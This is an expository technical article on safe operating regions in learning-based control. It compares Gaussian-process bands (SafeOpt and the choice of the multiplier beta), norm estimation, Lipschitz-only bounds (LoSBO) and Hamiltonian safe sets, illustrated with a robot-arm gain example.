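# Safe operating regions for learning-based control without Gaussian or single-measurement assumptions

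## What a safe operating region is and what the usual assumptions simplify

A safe operating region is the set of settings or states that a method classifies as safe for a control system, at a stated confidence, from the data so far. The idea comes from learning-based control, which applies machine learning to measured data to design or adjust controllers, usually because nobody has an accurate enough model of the machine. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which the designer may know the machine's behaviour, and even its safety constraints, only partly or not at all. The designer then has to estimate the region from experiments while keeping those experiments inside it.

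A bad trial on hardware can break something, whereas in simulation it only wastes a little computing time. According to *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026), many candidate controller settings for a robot joint lead to instability, violent overshoot or a motor stuck at its maximum output. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) notes that a failure can seriously damage the robot and its surroundings. Patients can also be at risk. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm from which much of this work descends, and one of the paper's two applications was choosing electrical stimulation for people with spinal cord injuries.

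### One gain and an unknown margin

Suppose a motor swings a robot arm past an obstacle, and its controller has one adjustable number, a gain $a$ between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the motor corrects position errors. In each experiment, the engineer picks a gain, runs the arm through its task for a few seconds, and records the smallest clearance between arm and obstacle, minus the clearance that the safety rules require. This gives a noisy measurement of the safety margin. The true margin must be at least 0, but the engineer doesn't know its value for untried gains.

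The input is whatever the designer can choose, here the gain, and a method draws the region over the possible inputs. The constraint function $g$ maps each gain to its true margin, so a gain is safe when $g(a) \geq 0$. The engineer can handle any other threshold by shifting $g$ by a constant. The initial safe set holds the gains that the engineer knows to be safe before learning starts, for example only $a = 0.30$. Learning needs this set so that the first experiment is safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics a simulation or expert knowledge can often supply such a starting point, typically one that performs poorly.

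After a few experiments the method computes a confidence band: at every gain, a lower limit $\ell(a)$ and an upper limit $u(a)$ between which the true margin should lie, with a confidence whose exact meaning differs between methods. The safe operating region is then

$$S = \{a : \ell(a) \geq 0\}.$$

An input enters the safe region only if the lowest margin in its band is high enough. Suppose the band runs from 1.2 to 4.0 cm at gain 0.35, and from −0.8 to 4.6 cm at gain 0.50. The middle of the band at 0.50 is 1.9 cm, but that gain is excluded because its margin could still be negative. If one more experiment at 0.40 narrowed the band at 0.50 to between 0.3 and 3.3 cm, the gain of 0.50 would enter the region, even though the middle of its band would fall slightly to 1.8 cm.

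Sui and colleagues also certify settings using a limit on how steeply the margin can change. If the margin cannot change by more than 20 cm per unit of gain, a lower limit of 1.2 cm at gain 0.35 certifies every gain within $1.2/20 = 0.06$ of it, from 0.29 to 0.41. With this method, a search that starts at gain 0.30 cannot reach safe gains above 0.7 if all gains between 0.6 and 0.7 are unsafe. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only to come close to the best setting that is safely reachable from the initial safe set, which may be much worse than the best setting overall.

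The region is an estimate, so it may be too small, which leaves the engineer with a sluggish arm, or too large, in which case the arm may hit the obstacle. A collision is more likely than it would be if the algorithm chose its experiments at random. SafeOpt considers the inputs in the region that might enlarge it or might be the best, and tries the one with the widest band, so it may well choose a wrongly admitted gain near the edge of the region.

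### Two places where a Gaussian can enter

The usual way to get the band uses the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, twice. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, write the two uses as separate equations, and it helps to keep them apart. In the notation of the arm they are

$$y = g(a) + w, \quad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad\qquad g \sim \mathcal{GP}(0, k).$$

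The expression on the left describes the measurement noise, with a reading $y$ equal to the true margin plus a Gaussian error. The expression on the right describes the prior, the belief about the whole curve $g$ before any data arrive. The prior is a Gaussian process, which means that the margins at any finite set of gains are jointly Gaussian. The kernel $k$ sets how much the margin at one gain reveals about the margin at another.

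Neither assumption implies the other. An engineer may expect occasional very large errors in the readings and still model the curve with a Gaussian process, or may accept Gaussian noise but doubt that a Gaussian process suits the curve. People tend to adopt both because the resulting estimate of the curve is then also Gaussian and can be computed with a formula.

Noise is called heteroscedastic when its spread depends on the input, which for the arm is the gain. A high gain amplifies sensor errors and small disturbances, so ten repeat runs might scatter by a millimetre at gain 0.2 and by a centimetre at gain 0.9. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, built a synthetic test in which the noise had a spread proportional to the input and heavy tails, meaning that large errors are more common than under a Gaussian of similar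 spread. A standard method that assumed a constant spread and thin tails tried unsafe inputs, while their own method did not. The comparison is rather hard on the standard method, because they gave it a noise level of $10^{-5}$ when the scale of the actual noise at an input of 0.5 was 0.1, ten thousand times larger. The test shows that a badly wrong noise level is dangerous, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the heavy tails or the changing spread.

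Whether noise is Gaussian is also a separate question from whether its spread depends on the input, since either kind of noise can have a constant or a changing spread. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, still recommend assuming constant-spread Gaussian noise as a starting point, mainly because it leaves only one number to estimate. They warn that outliers badly distort the predictions of a model built on this assumption, and that models of input-dependent noise tend to need more data. To get a plausible range for the noise, they suggest repeating the starting setting several times before tuning. For the arm, this would show the scatter at gain 0.30 but not at 0.9.

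A prior depends on the input when its mean, spread or smoothness changes with the gain. The mean should slope if the engineer expects the margin to shrink as the gain rises, and the spread should change if the engineer is surer about low gains than high ones. The smoothness should change too if the margin is likely to stay nearly flat up to 0.7 and then plunge as the arm starts to oscillate. The common prior expresses none of this because it combines a constant mean with a stationary kernel. Such a kernel depends only on the distance between two gains, so 0.80 and 0.85 are as closely related as 0.10 and 0.15. Of the 110 papers on tuning real hardware that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three report a prior mean other than zero or a constant. A stationary kernel can be unsafe because exploration starts where the machine is calm, and a smoothness fitted to those early readings can make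 the band too narrow where the margin falls sharply.

Even with a constant prior and constant noise, the band is narrow near tested gains and wide far from them, so a change in its width does not imply that the prior or the noise varies.

### What "single measurement" can mean

The phrase "single measurement" has no standard meaning in this field. It covers three simplifications, and a method can drop one while keeping the others.

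One simplification is to take a single reading per tested input, as in the standard tuning loop that Stenger and colleagues describe. Suppose that a gain of 0.6 gives a margin reading of 0.5 cm. The true margin might be 1.5 cm with an error of −1 cm, or −0.5 cm with an error of +1 cm, and the reading alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The method has to assume the size of the error or estimate it from readings at other gains. Repeating the trial reduces the problem, but Sui and colleagues point out that even repeated trials of one input determine its true value only up to some statistical error.

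Another simplification is to track a single safety quantity. The original SafeOpt defines safety as performance never falling below a threshold, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, analyze the same setting. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that in robotics a controller can perform well and still be unsafe. A high gain, for example, may give a low average tracking error but also cause overshoot or demand more from the motor than it can deliver. They therefore allow any number of constraint functions $g_1, \dots, g_q$, all of which an input must satisfy. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, apply multiple constraints to a real Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. The arm must stay within 90 degrees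 of its reference position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright.

The last simplification is to judge safety at a single moment. The arm's margin partly avoids this because it is the smallest clearance over a whole run, and the pendulum limits apply to the largest angle over 1,000 time steps. But the machine keeps operating after the run ends. Schoellig and colleagues stress that a machine that meets a constraint now may still violate it later, because some states satisfy every constraint yet lead unavoidably to a violation. An arm moving at full speed 2 cm from the obstacle is in such a state. The machine may also change over weeks. Stenger and colleagues discuss tuning under actuator wear, where old data gradually stop describing the current machine.

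### Regions over parameters, states and control actions

The safe region in the arm example is a set of controller parameters. The engineer fixes the gain before the run, and the certificate covers the whole run if the task and starting conditions resemble those of the experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues need no model of the robot's dynamics because they learn directly how the parameters affect the margins. However, such a region does not help rescue a run that has started to go wrong.

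A region over states describes where the machine may be, for instance which combinations of position and speed are acceptable for the arm. Its central requirement is forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts in the region never leaves it. Checking this requires knowing something about how one state leads to the next, so the methods typically learn the dynamics, and their uncertainty is about the next state rather than the margin of a finished run. In the simulations reported in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the designer starts with only a linear approximation of the process, and the region expands as the learned model becomes less uncertain.

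A region over control actions contains the commands that are safe in the current state, so it changes with the state. Safety filters use this kind of region to check the command another controller proposes. If the command is safe, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest safe command.

A certificate of one kind does not carry over to another. A region over states may guarantee only that some safe command exists at each state in it, not that the controller with gain 0.5 will choose that command. Mesbahi and Pasumarti (2025) combine all three kinds in one design in a student project, *Set Learning for Black-Box Systems via Dual Gaussian Process Control Barrier Functions*. In their simulated grid world, the certified region over states grew from 38.7% to 74.2% of the cells in ten episodes, but there were five collisions in that time, so a region's growth is not evidence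 that its certificate holds.

### Four sets of assumptions

Some assumption has to connect the gains that the engineer has tried with those still untried. Four approaches differ mainly in which one they choose:

- The Gaussian process approach assumes that the noise is Gaussian, or at least sub-Gaussian (with tails no heavier than some Gaussian's), and that the unknown function is either a draw from a Gaussian process or has a known limit on its RKHS norm, a number that measures how irregular a function is relative to the chosen kernel.
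- The fixed-bounds approach assumes hard limits in place of a distribution, such as a maximum slope for the function and a maximum size for the reading error, or, where errors have no maximum, a limit on a moment such as the variance.
- The sampling approach assumes that the engineer can simulate the noise, and in some versions the whole unknown function, and it makes the band wide enough to contain a large number of random draws.
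- The calibration approach assumes only that data held back from training and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, and it sets the width of its predictions from the errors on the held-back data.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) sensibly proposes that safety should depend only on assumptions the user can verify and interpret. The labels can mislead a user who applies this test, because actual methods mix the approaches. The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues samples the noise, so it accepts almost any noise the engineer can simulate, but it still needs the RKHS norm of the unknown function. Their 2026 method also samples the function, so it no longer needs the norm, but the engineer has to justify a random model of the whole function instead.

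## The case for a Gaussian process model

Hardware experiments take time and wear out the machine, so a tuning method has to work with a few dozen at most. The best argument for a Gaussian process is that it can work with so few. Each measurement narrows the uncertainty band at every gain that the kernel treats as related to the tested one, and leaves the band at its full width far away. An engineer tuning the robot arm can therefore use a formula to calculate both a prediction for every untried gain and its uncertainty.

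### From one reading to a band

Suppose that the engineer has tested $n$ gains and collected the readings in a vector $y_n$. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance of the margin at any gain $a$ are

$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_n, \qquad s_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_n(a)^\top (K_n + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(a).$$

The vector $k_n(a)$ holds the kernel values between $a$ and the tested gains, the matrix $K_n$ holds the kernel values among the tested gains, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The band is $\mu_n(a) \pm \beta s_n(a)$, and most of the trouble with this approach comes from having to choose the multiplier $\beta$.

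Take the arm, with margins in centimetres, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, so that a typical reading is off by a millimetre. One run at gain 0.30 gives a reading of 0.8. For a gain whose correlation with 0.30 is $\rho$, the formulas shrink to

$$\mu = \frac{0.8\,\rho}{1.01}, \qquad s^2 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1.01}.$$

A neighbour with correlation 0.9 has a mean margin of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.44. At $\beta = 2$ its lower limit is about −0.18, so it stays out of the region even though its mean is well above zero. A closer neighbour, with correlation 0.99, has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Its lower limit at $\beta = 2$ is about 0.44, so it enters the region. At $\beta = 5$, however, its lower limit falls to about −0.08 and it stays out.

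Converting correlations into gains requires a kernel. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, $k(a,a') = \exp(-(a-a')^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades. With $\ell = 0.2$, the two neighbours are at gains of about 0.39 and 0.33. After one run, the whole region extends from about 0.23 to 0.37 at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 5$, it is about a third as wide, extending from about 0.28 to 0.32.

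If the engineer makes a second run at gain 0.37 and again reads 0.8, the lower limit at gain 0.45 rises from −0.72 to 0.14 (at $\beta = 2$), and the region now reaches to about 0.46. Two runs are enough to certify nearly a quarter of all possible gains, but only because the kernel rules out, or at least makes very unlikely, a margin that stays flat up to 0.37 and then collapses.

The formula for $s_n$ uses the tested gains but not the readings. If the first run had given −3 instead of 0.8, the band would have been just as narrow, even though this prior makes −3 very improbable. Engineers often refit the kernel's parameters as data come in, and a surprising reading can then widen the band, but the standard guarantees assume a fixed kernel.

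### How SafeOpt enlarges the region

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, turns the band into a procedure. In each round it computes the new band and intersects it with all the earlier ones, so that limits can only tighten. It then extends the previous region $S_{t-1}$ with the help of a known maximum slope $L$:

$$S_t = \{a' : \ell_t(a) - L\,|a - a'| \geq 0 \ \text{ for some } a \in S_{t-1}\}.$$

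A gain in the region might be the best setting if its upper limit is at least as high as the highest lower limit in the region. A gain might enlarge the region if a margin as high as its upper limit would certify some gain outside it. Among these candidates, SafeOpt tests the one with the widest band, then repeats the process. A variant popular in robotics drops $L$ and admits a gain when its lower limit is at or above zero, as in the example of the arm.

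If the band misses the true margin in one round, the intersection step keeps that margin outside the band in every later round, whatever the new readings are. The search for expanders also needs a finite grid of inputs, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* puts the practical limit at about three tuned parameters.

The same idea works for regions over states. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* reports a two-state simulation in which the certified region grew by 27.7% over twelve rounds with no violations. In a second simulation, of three connected water tanks, the levels stayed within their limits for about 2,000 seconds, whereas a controller without the safety layer let one tank fall below its lower limit of 45%, to 44.8%.

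A clean record like this is weaker evidence than it looks. During the first three rounds of the two-state simulation, the model's nominal 95% intervals contained only 37% of the test points, yet no failure occurred, presumably because the controller had enough margin to tolerate the error.

The same study compared kernels on identical data and showed that picking one by default is risky. With the squared-exponential kernel, nominal 95% intervals covered only 34% of the test points, and the typical error was about five times the model's predicted standard deviation. With a quadratic kernel, the intervals covered every test point. That kernel matched the unknown dynamics in this test, which were quadratic, but an engineer with a real process would not have known to choose it.

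### Two reasons to believe the band

There are two ways to justify a value of $\beta$, and they rest on different assumptions about the unknown function.

On the Bayesian view, the function is a random draw from the prior. At any single gain, the true margin then lies within about two standard deviations of the posterior mean with probability 95%, which is probably where the popular choice $\beta = 2$ comes from. But a safe region needs the band to hold at every gain at once, and the worst deviation over many inputs is larger than the deviation at one of them. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much larger for a simulated system with two states and one control. There, the band needed $\beta = 4.26$ to hold at every input with a probability of only 50%. That system's domain spans many length scales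 and the arm's single gain spans only five, so the arm would need a smaller $\beta$. Still, people use $\beta = 2$ for the whole range of gains, although its 95% probability applies to only one gain at a time.

The other justification treats the function as fixed and unknown, and puts all the randomness into the noise. It requires that the function's RKHS norm be at most some known $B$. It also requires sub-Gaussian noise with a known parameter $R$, which plays the part of a standard deviation: Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has $R = 0.1$. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, give the multiplier in its current form:

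$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}K_n\right)}\right)}.$$

With this $\beta_n$, the probability is at least $1-\delta$ that the band contains the function at every input and after every number of readings. The term $B$ accounts for what is still unknown about the function after the readings, and the square root accounts for the noise. The square root grows as the allowed failure probability $\delta$ shrinks and as the determinant grows. The determinant measures how much information about the function the tested inputs could have provided in total. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the value the engineer enters into the regression, and it need not equal the true variance.

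For the arm after one reading, with $R = \sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $\beta = B + 3.7$. The cautious $\beta = 5$ from the example therefore corresponds to a belief that the norm is at most 1.3. No belief about the norm gives $\beta = 2$, because when $R = \sigma$ the square root alone exceeds 2 at any confidence of 87% or more. The theorem therefore doesn't support a band with $\beta = 2$, though such a band could still be valid, since the formula is a sufficient condition and often gives a larger $\beta$ than necessary.

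With the kernel above, the smoothest curve that has a margin of 0.8 at both gain 0.30 and gain 0.37 has a norm of 0.81. A curve that drops from 0.8 to −0.8 between those two gains has a norm of at least 4.6. Setting $B = 1.3$ therefore rules out such a drop before the arm has moved. If the arm does start to oscillate violently somewhere in that interval, the engineer has ruled out by assumption the hazard that the region was supposed to avoid.

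The formula for a fixed function does not require Gaussian noise. The errors can have any distribution with thin enough tails, including a bounded one, and their spread can change with the gain as long as $R$ covers the noisiest case. This makes the bounds needlessly wide at gains with less noise. If readings at gain 0.9 scatter by a centimetre, $R$ has to be about 1 everywhere. The reading of 0.8 at gain 0.30 then certifies nothing, whatever $\sigma$ the engineer enters, even though readings at that gain are accurate to a millimetre. The formula does not apply to heavy-tailed noise, since no finite $R$ covers it.

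Computing time can also undermine the guarantee, because exact regression is slow on large data sets and most fast approximations lack a band that holds at every input. The number of operations in exact regression grows with the cube of the number of readings. This is manageable for thirty tuning runs, but a model of the dynamics may collect a reading at every time step. Jagdt and colleagues derive a band that holds at every input for an approximation built from a fixed set of sine and cosine waves. It includes two extra terms for the part of the function that the waves cannot reproduce. In a simulated pendulum, the approximate model explored about as well as the exact one, and its computing time hardly depended on the number of initial readings.

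### What happens when β is a guess

Published implementations seldom use the justified multiplier. Fiedler and colleagues found a constant, usually 2, in its place, which loses the safety guarantee that the accompanying theory provides. They suspect that people avoid the older formulas because one has very large constants and another contains a quantity that is hard to evaluate.

One defence is that constant values of $\beta$ work in practice. Several groups have tuned real robots with $\beta$ at 2, 3 or 4 and reported success. An engineer who can accept an occasional crash may reasonably do the same, perhaps adjusting $\beta$ after a bad run. But SafeOpt is meant for cases where no crash is acceptable, so the engineer cannot find a good $\beta$ by trial and error, because a failed trial would mean a crash.

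*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* measures how often the heuristic fails on artificial functions whose norm is known to be 10. In one test, the researchers generated 100 such functions, drew 10,000 data sets from each, and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. On average, it did not for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This number somewhat overstates the heuristic's risk, because the researchers took readings from only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the band, and a careful algorithm would not certify inputs so far from its data.

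The more relevant test ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions and counted the runs that tried at least one unsafe input. The researchers set the safety threshold just below each function's average, so many inputs were unsafe. They compared SafeOpt with its multiplier fixed at 2 to Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for the same algorithm with a properly computed multiplier. They ran Real-β-SafeOpt with a correct norm bound, one that was four times too small, and one that was twice too large. The confidence shortfall was 1%. Final performance is the height of the best input found, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the function's true maximum.

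| Multiplier | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Computed, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Computed, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Computed, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

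The researchers lead with 2,862 failures in 10,000 runs, which is the result for the worst of the 100 functions. The average is about one run in 25. The worst case matters here because the theorem covers each fixed function separately, and an engineer with one robot has only one function. A single function with a 28% failure rate is therefore enough to refute a claim of 99% safety. The experiment with $B = 2.5$ fails by the same standard, even though its average failure rate of 0.859% is below the 1% target.

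Real-β-SafeOpt is a good alternative to guessing the multiplier $\beta$. It had no violations in a million runs when the norm bound $B$ was set to the correct norm. But this raised $\beta$ from 2 to above 10, and in nearly a third of the runs the algorithm could then find no input to test. When $B$ was twice the correct norm, this happened in two thirds of the runs. Engineers usually handle an uncertain number by adding a wide safety factor, but here that mostly stops the learning.

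Mathematicians can write the RKHS norm in several exact forms, for example as an energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, but Fiedler and colleagues argue that no one can currently derive a reliable upper bound $B$ on it for a real machine from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know roughly how fast the clearance changes with the gain, or how stiff the arm is, but neither fact can be converted into an RKHS norm. Trying to choose a conservative bound doesn't help, because without a sense of scale one cannot tell whether 5 or 500 is cautious. Fiedler and colleagues therefore stopped using the norm for safety and relied on limits on slope and noise instead.

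The condition that the norm is at most $B$ also requires the norm to be finite, which depends on the kernel. A function can have a finite norm under one length scale but not under another, so the engineer has to find a suitable kernel before choosing $B$.

### Estimating the norm from data

If prior knowledge can't supply the norm, the experiments might. The obvious estimate is the norm of the posterior mean, which can be computed directly but tends to approach the true norm from below, and underestimating the norm is the dangerous error. The estimate is low because, after a handful of readings, the posterior mean is a smooth curve through a few points and misses the bumps between them.

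*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) corrects for this in two steps. It first trains a small neural network on artificial functions with known norms. The network takes the norm of the posterior mean and a measure of how densely the readings cover the inputs, and predicts the true norm. The algorithm then generates many random functions that agree with the readings up to noise, and accepts the prediction only if it exceeds the average norm of those functions plus a statistical margin. If it doesn't, the algorithm generates more functions and eventually multiplies the prediction by a user-chosen safety factor.

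In an example with a true norm of 1, the check required a value of at least 5.71 after five readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method is therefore conservative at first and becomes less so as data accumulate, which a fixed guess cannot do. On a real Furuta pendulum, it tuned two controller parameters over 15 samples without a failure. That result is encouraging, but 15 samples are far too few to test a 90% confidence level. The proof covers only the norm estimate, and Tokmak and colleagues left a proof of safety for later.

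The proof also needs the random functions to have, on average, a norm at least as large as that of the true function. The paper acknowledges that this can fail when the true function is very irregular and there are few readings. The user sets a cap on the random functions' coefficients, which limits how irregular they can be. With a low cap, the check accepts almost any prediction. In one demonstration, the cap was deliberately set too low, which made the statistical guarantee worthless, and the algorithm stayed safe only because the neural network happened to predict well.

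A follow-up, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), closes the gap in the proof. Its method generates 1,000 random functions through the readings and sorts them by norm. It then discards a limited number of the largest norms and uses the next largest as $B$, instead of averaging. At the paper's settings, the theory allows it to discard nearly 80 of the 1,000. The neural network still sets a minimum for the estimate, but the guarantee no longer depends on it. The method also estimates separate norms for small boxes around the tested inputs, because a single global norm makes the algorithm overly cautious where the function is smooth. The function is often roughest where the machine is unsafe, for instance where a controller goes from barely stable to unstable.

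Their safety theorem guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the entire learning process stays safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This allows up to about an 11% chance of failure, which is large for a robot that breaks when it fails. The test results looked better, as the estimated norm fell below the true norm in two of 200 artificial tests, and 30 iterations on the pendulum produced no unsafe experiment. In simulated walking robots with up to eight tuned parameters, the method improved the controllers safely, whereas SafeOpt with a guessed norm either violated the safety limit or made little progress.

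The trouble is that, in place of a known norm, the theorem assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The 200 artificial tests used functions built in much the same way as the random ones, so they could hardly contradict this assumption, but a real robot might. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption amounts to a prior on the unknown function and puts them "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. Their method therefore returns to the other justification of $\beta$, except that the prior is a recipe for random functions rather than a Gaussian process. The engineer guesses a distribution instead of a number, but can at least plot some draws and see whether they look like plausible margins.

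Other recent work, such as that of Jagdt and colleagues, still requires $B$. In their pendulum simulation, they estimated it beforehand from noise-free samples of the model's error, which can't be obtained from a real pendulum.

### What a prior over the dynamics can buy

The study by Oh and colleagues gives the best recent evidence that, if the prior is right, a Gaussian process is worth the extra effort compared with a plain limit on slope.

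They compute a region over states: all the starting points from which some control can keep the system out of trouble for a given time. The standard calculation needs the dynamics $f(x,u)$, the velocity that results from control $u$ in state $x$, but only through a quantity called the Hamiltonian,

$$H(x,p) = \max_u \, p^\top f(x,u).$$

If $p$ points in the direction in which safety improves fastest, $H$ is the best rate of improvement that any control can achieve. Replacing $H$ with a lower bound can only shrink the region, so the bound is enough for safety without identifying $f$.

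An earlier method, from 2025, builds the lower bound from recorded velocities. It takes a velocity $v_i$ observed at state $x_i$ and subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from $x_i$ at a fixed rate $L$, the largest rate at which the dynamics can change with the state. Oh and colleagues put a Gaussian process prior on the dynamics and use the posterior mean minus $\beta$ standard deviations:

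$$\hat H(x,p) = \max_u \left\{ p^\top \mu(x,u) - \beta \sqrt{p^\top \Sigma(x,u)\, p} \right\},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the velocity. Both methods received the same 100 noise-free observations. The earlier one recovered 51.3% of the true safe set. The new one recovered between 68.3% and 78.8%, depending on how small a failure probability they asked for.

That range is for a $\beta$ whose guarantee covers only the grid points used to solve the problem numerically. A larger $\beta$ extends the guarantee to all states and controls in between, but it removes much of the gain.

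| Allowed failure probability | β, grid only | Safe set recovered | β, whole domain | Safe set recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.26 | 78.8% | 5.48 | 69.8% |
| 0.1 | 4.73 | 74.6% | 6.45 | 63.0% |
| 0.01 | 5.32 | 70.9% | 7.33 | 54.5% |
| 0.001 | 5.63 | 68.3% | 8.02 | 48.7% |

At the strictest level, the version for the whole domain recovers slightly less than the earlier method. However, Oh and colleagues computed the earlier method's $L$ from the true dynamics, which gave it an advantage it would not have in the field. The larger $\beta$ is also much more cautious than necessary. When they asked for a 50% chance that the band holds, it held in 99.7% of simulated cases.

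The improvement relies on a Gaussian process prior. A single $L$ must be large enough for the region where the dynamics change fastest, so it inflates the uncertainty everywhere else, while the posterior standard deviation stays small near the observations and grows only where data are scarce. Oh and colleagues attribute the improvement to this local behaviour. However, their method also considers every allowed control, whereas the earlier one considers only the controls in the data, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The prior in this first test was also correct by construction, because they drew the true dynamics from the same Gaussian process that the method assumed.

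In a second test, the prior was wrong. The dynamics were random polynomials, and the method fitted the kernel's parameters to 50 noise-free observations. The region recovered 92.4% of the true safe set with a squared-exponential kernel and 57.0% with a Matérn kernel, which assumes rougher functions. The earlier method recovered 11.4%. All of these regions lay inside the true one, so the gain can survive a wrong prior, at least for one smooth system. The guarantee did not apply, though, because it requires correct dynamics in the prior and a $\beta$ checked at every grid point, and the test checked only 10,000 of 100 million. Neither test included noisy observations, so they don't show how well the method would handle the arm's imperfect readings.

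## The case for fixed bounds or moments instead of a distribution

Computing a safe region for the arm requires no probability model if there are known limits on how fast the clearance can change with the gain and how far off a reading can be. If the errors have no maximum, limits on their average and spread can serve a similar purpose. Both options require weaker assumptions about the noise than a Gaussian model does, so they usually certify a smaller region.

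### A reading minus its largest possible error

The algorithm that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs two numbers for safety. One is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is the technical name for the maximum slope that SafeOpt also uses. The other is a limit $E$ on the size of any reading error. After a reading $y_t$ at gain $a_t$, LoSBO adds to the region every gain $a$ for which

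$$y_t - E - L\,|a - a_t| \geq 0.$$

The true margin at the tested gain is at least $y_t - E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,|a - a_t|$ between $a_t$ and $a$. If both limits are correct, every gain in the region is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability.

Take $L = 20$ cm per unit of gain, as before, and suppose that no reading is off by more than 3 mm. A reading of 0.8 cm at gain 0.30 then guarantees a true margin of at least 0.5 cm, which certifies every gain within $0.5/20 = 0.025$, from 0.275 to 0.325. The Gaussian process certified 0.28 to 0.32 from the same reading at $\beta = 5$, and 0.23 to 0.37 at $\beta = 2$, so LoSBO is not far behind after one run, but it falls behind later. If every reading is 0.8 cm, LoSBO needs six runs to certify a gain of 0.45, which the Gaussian process at $\beta = 2$ certified after two. LoSBO is slower because it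 allows for the margin to start falling at the maximum slope just past the last tested gain, while the Gaussian process extends the trend of earlier readings.

LoSBO still fits a Gaussian process, but uses it only to choose the next experiment within the region. A badly chosen $\beta$ or kernel can therefore waste trials but cannot make the region unsafe. The region is a union of intervals, or of balls when there are several parameters, so a variant of the algorithm can search each ball separately, without a grid. This lets it tune more parameters than SafeOpt.

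In the test on 100 artificial functions, LoSBO had no violations in a million runs. SafeOpt with the correct norm was just as safe, but nearly a third of its runs never started exploring, compared with 0.018% of LoSBO's. LoSBO's final performance was also better, at 90.90% against 82.45%. It ran with $\beta = 2$, which is too small for a valid band on these functions, and the researchers think this optimistic setting helped it find good inputs.

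The conditions suited LoSBO, however. The researchers drew the errors uniformly between −0.01 and 0.01, so the errors had a maximum. They computed $L$ from the true function and started each run at an input whose true margin was at least $E$. Further tests used a wrong kernel but kept the slope and noise limits correct. With a length scale four times too long, SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs in roughly a tenth of its runs (the paper's two figures for this do not quite agree), even though it had the correct norm. These tests are good evidence that LoSBO tolerates a bad kernel, but they don't show what happens when $L$ or $E$ is wrong.

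The researchers set $E$ to twice the true maximum error to avoid false alarms. A gain with a true margin of zero is safe, but measurement error can make its reading negative and trigger an emergency stop. With $E$ doubled, no newly certified gain can produce a negative reading. LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of getting close to the best safely reachable setting. The researchers suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore in some contrived cases, though they have not encountered one.

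Unlike $R$ in the sub-Gaussian formula, the limit $E$ can depend on the input. If errors stay below 3 mm at gain 0.30 but can reach 3 cm at gain 0.9, the engineer can use a different $E$ at each gain and still certify as much from the reading of 0.8 at gain 0.30 as before. According to the paper, its proof allows for this and for errors with different upper and lower limits, but its experiments use a constant limit.

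### What one bad reading can do

LoSBO is most sensitive to its highest readings. When the engineer repeats a run at one gain, each reading gives a lower limit on the same margin, and LoSBO uses the highest of these limits. This is valid as long as the bound $E$ holds. But suppose the true margin at gain 0.30 is 0.8 cm and a faulty sensor reads 3 cm. LoSBO then certifies every gain up to 0.435, although the margin could reach zero at 0.34. Later readings cannot correct the mistake, because LoSBO never removes a gain from the region.

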